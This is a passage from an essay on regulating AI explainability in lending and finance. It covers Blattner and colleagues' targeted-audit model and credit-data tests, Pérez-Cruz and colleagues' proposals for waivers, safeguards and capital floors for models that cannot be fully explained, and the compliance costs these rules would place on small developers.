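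Testing alone works less well in lending. An accuracy figure does not help an applicant whose file contains someone else's debts. Tests on past loans may also be a poor guide to how a model will perform in a recession. A regulator could instead fine lenders for bad results, but Blattner and colleagues note that the results arrive late and that a regulator cannot easily tell a bad model from bad luck. Lenders who feared such fines might also refuse people who would have repaid.

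### Explanations for a named purpose

Under the fourth rule, the law might require refusal letters that help applicants find wrong data, and a summary that helps supervisors find discrimination. It would not require a heatmap for radiologists unless a trial showed that it helped them. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess make the most precise argument for such a rule, using an economic model in which a regulator and a lender have different aims.

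The lender wants accurate predictions, while the regulator wants both accuracy and something else, such as similar approval rates for minority and majority applicants. When a model has hundreds of inputs, the regulator can take in only a summary of it, in the form of a linear formula that approximates the model's scores from a few inputs.

- **Allow only simple models.** The lender must use a linear formula with a few inputs. The regulator can read and control every weight, but the lender loses whatever the other inputs would have predicted.
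- **Allow complex models and audit the summary.** The lender may use any model, provided that the weights in its summary match those the regulator sets. The lender still controls everything that the summary leaves out.

Call the lender's preferred model L and the regulator's R. The regulator does better with the audit exactly when:

error in summarising (L − R) < error in summarising R

Each error is the average squared gap left after fitting the best linear formula to the permitted inputs. The audit therefore does better when such a formula can describe the disagreement between the two sides more accurately than it can describe a good credit model.

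For example, a credit line secured on the applicant's home may be a good sign in normal times and a bad one in a recession. The lender cares about the average over both conditions, while the regulator cares about the recession. If this is their only disagreement, a summary that includes this input captures all of it, and the left-hand error is zero. If their disagreement is spread over hundreds of small interactions between inputs, a simple model may be the better choice.

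General-purpose tools describe the model's average behaviour as fully as possible, so their summaries might include past defaults and leave out the home credit line. The regulator does better with a targeted summary, built from the inputs that best predict the disagreement. When the regulator is checking for discrimination, these are the inputs that best predict whether an applicant belongs to a minority, even if they barely help predict default.

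The result depends on several conditions:

- Both sides measure their losses as squared errors, and their aims differ only in the scores they would ideally give.
- The summary is linear, and the lender can choose from every possible model.
- The regulator knows as much about the data as the lender does, and so knows which weights to demand.

The last condition is the least realistic, since lenders hold the data. The regulator needs neither restriction if the two sides agree on how likely each borrower is to repay and differ only in which groups of borrowers they care about, because one sufficiently flexible model then suits both.

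### The test on credit data

Blattner and colleagues tested this on about 300,000 US credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. The models predicted who would default within two years, and each summary had five inputs. The simulated lender approved everyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying. The models did not use race or ethnicity, but the researchers used estimates of these, based on names and addresses, to measure the approval gap.

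| Model | Majority approval rate minus minority rate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, unrestricted | 4.55 points | 0.0934 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.79 points | 0.1103 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.00 point | 0.1142 |
| Complex, with a general-purpose summary | 0.87 points | 0.1025 |
| Complex, with a targeted summary | 0.04 points | 0.1031 |

With the targeted summary, the approval gap almost vanished, and the complex model still predicted better than either simple one. But the restriction removed more than half of the complex model's accuracy advantage over the lender's simple model, a larger loss than the paper's phrase "only a small cost" suggests.

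In a second test, the regulator cared only about a recession, while the lender gave it a weight of 20%. The researchers assumed that a group of recently refused applicants would all default in a recession and all repay in good times. In the recession, the complex model with a targeted summary had an error of 0.156, against 0.175 for the regulator's simple model. The researchers conclude that both sides gain, which holds if the alternative is a simple model chosen by the regulator. But under the lender's own weighting of recession and good times, the lender's error is 0.131 with the audited complex model and 0.123 with a simple model it chooses itself, so a lender might prefer the simpler rule.

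In the work by Blattner and colleagues, the summary goes to the regulator, who also limits what it may show, and borrowers never see an explanation. The results are therefore a good argument for letting lenders use complex models under a well-targeted audit, but not for showing customers a SHAP chart.

The main weakness of a purpose rule is that legislators have to anticipate the purposes. They would not have foreseen, for example, that an image classifier would identify horses by the photo credits on the pictures. A supervisor who checks only the inputs most closely linked to ethnicity could miss a model that penalises people with disabilities, so the law should also let authorities run broader searches. Legislators would also have to avoid purposes such as "promoting transparency", which are so vague that every product would need an explanation and any explanation would pass. Even so, a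 purpose rule fits the evidence better than a universal duty does, because a certifier can test whether an explanation achieves a stated purpose.

### Models that nobody can fully explain

Any duty to explain has to deal with systems that are too complex for present methods to explain. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) address this problem for banks and insurers in *Managing explanations*. They wrote the paper for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, but the views are their own.

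Existing guidance on financial models requires more scrutiny of riskier models, and it counts complexity as a risk. Supervisors therefore ask for the most explanation of the models that are hardest to explain.

For critical decisions, they suggest that supervisors could require inherently explainable models or sufficiently informative explanation methods, probably several at once. Supervisors could require a firm that wants to use a complex model to justify it by comparing it with simpler ones under a range of conditions. They could also allow some models that do not fully meet the standard, if these perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. Such waivers should cover only models that fall slightly short, and supervisors should consider how risky the use is.

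The firm would have to accept safeguards in return. These include frequent tests, sometimes by outsiders, of whether the outputs stay consistent, continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight, and automatic "circuit breakers" that halt the model in extreme conditions. If a flaw could seriously harm customers or the firm, the firm should be ready to stop using the model quickly. A bank with a neural credit model would presumably need to keep a scorecard ready to replace it.

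Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more cautious about models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold against losses. They would allow complex models only for certain risks, or apply a stricter floor to the results. If the standard method calls for €100 million and the bank's own model for €60 million, a floor of 70% of the standard amount requires the bank to hold €70 million, and a floor of 85% requires €85 million. A floor limits the damage from an error that nobody can explain. This works because holding too much capital is a fairly safe mistake, but hospitals and recruiters seldom have a safe side to err on.

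The waiver is better designed than an exemption like South Korea's, which covers whatever is technically infeasible to explain, because a developer cannot qualify for the waiver just by making a model complex. Someone must still judge that the model is clearly better, possibly from data that include no crisis. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say that authorities will need to train their staff even to understand the explanations firms submit.

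Large language models probably fall too far short on explainability to qualify for a waiver of this kind. Banks usually buy them and may never learn how the supplier trained them, and the reasoning a model writes out may not reflect how it reached its answer. According to the paper, this may confine such models to low-risk tasks. When the paper was published, supervisors disagreed about models bought from suppliers. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates considered a model unfit for use if the firm did not fully understand it. Read literally, this would exclude every large language model. US and Japanese guidance let firms adapt their checks, and the US guidance suggested varying the inputs and comparing the results with those of other models.

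### What small developers would pay

Nobody seems to have measured what each rule would cost a small company. The expensive parts of a universal duty to provide explanations are checking that the explanations are faithful and running user trials, which cost about the same however many copies the company sells. If they came to €200,000, a company with 10 hospital customers would have to recover €20,000 from each, while one with 400 would have to recover €500. A rule that required only testing would have the same problem, because a clinical validation study costs a small manufacturer as much as a large one.

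Requiring readable models would shift costs from certification to development. Rudin accepts that these models can take a lot of computing and expertise to build, and that many organisations have no analysts with the right training. The extra work may be worthwhile when the data are messy, as it was on New York's power grid. The company would save money on certification, because a certifier can read a one-page scorecard in an afternoon.

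A small company that builds on someone else's language model cannot look inside the model, however much it spends. A duty to explain is of little use in that case unless the law also requires the supplier to cooperate, as the amended AI Act now does for high-risk systems.

A loan refusal does the same harm whoever wrote the software, which is a reason not to exempt small developers altogether. Legislators who want to help them could reduce their compliance costs by naming only a few purposes for explanations and publishing a ready-made test for each. For refusal letters, the planted-error test described earlier would need only a standard set of files and a pass mark. A company of five people could run that test itself, but it would probably need a lawyer to work out what counts as a "meaningful" explanation.
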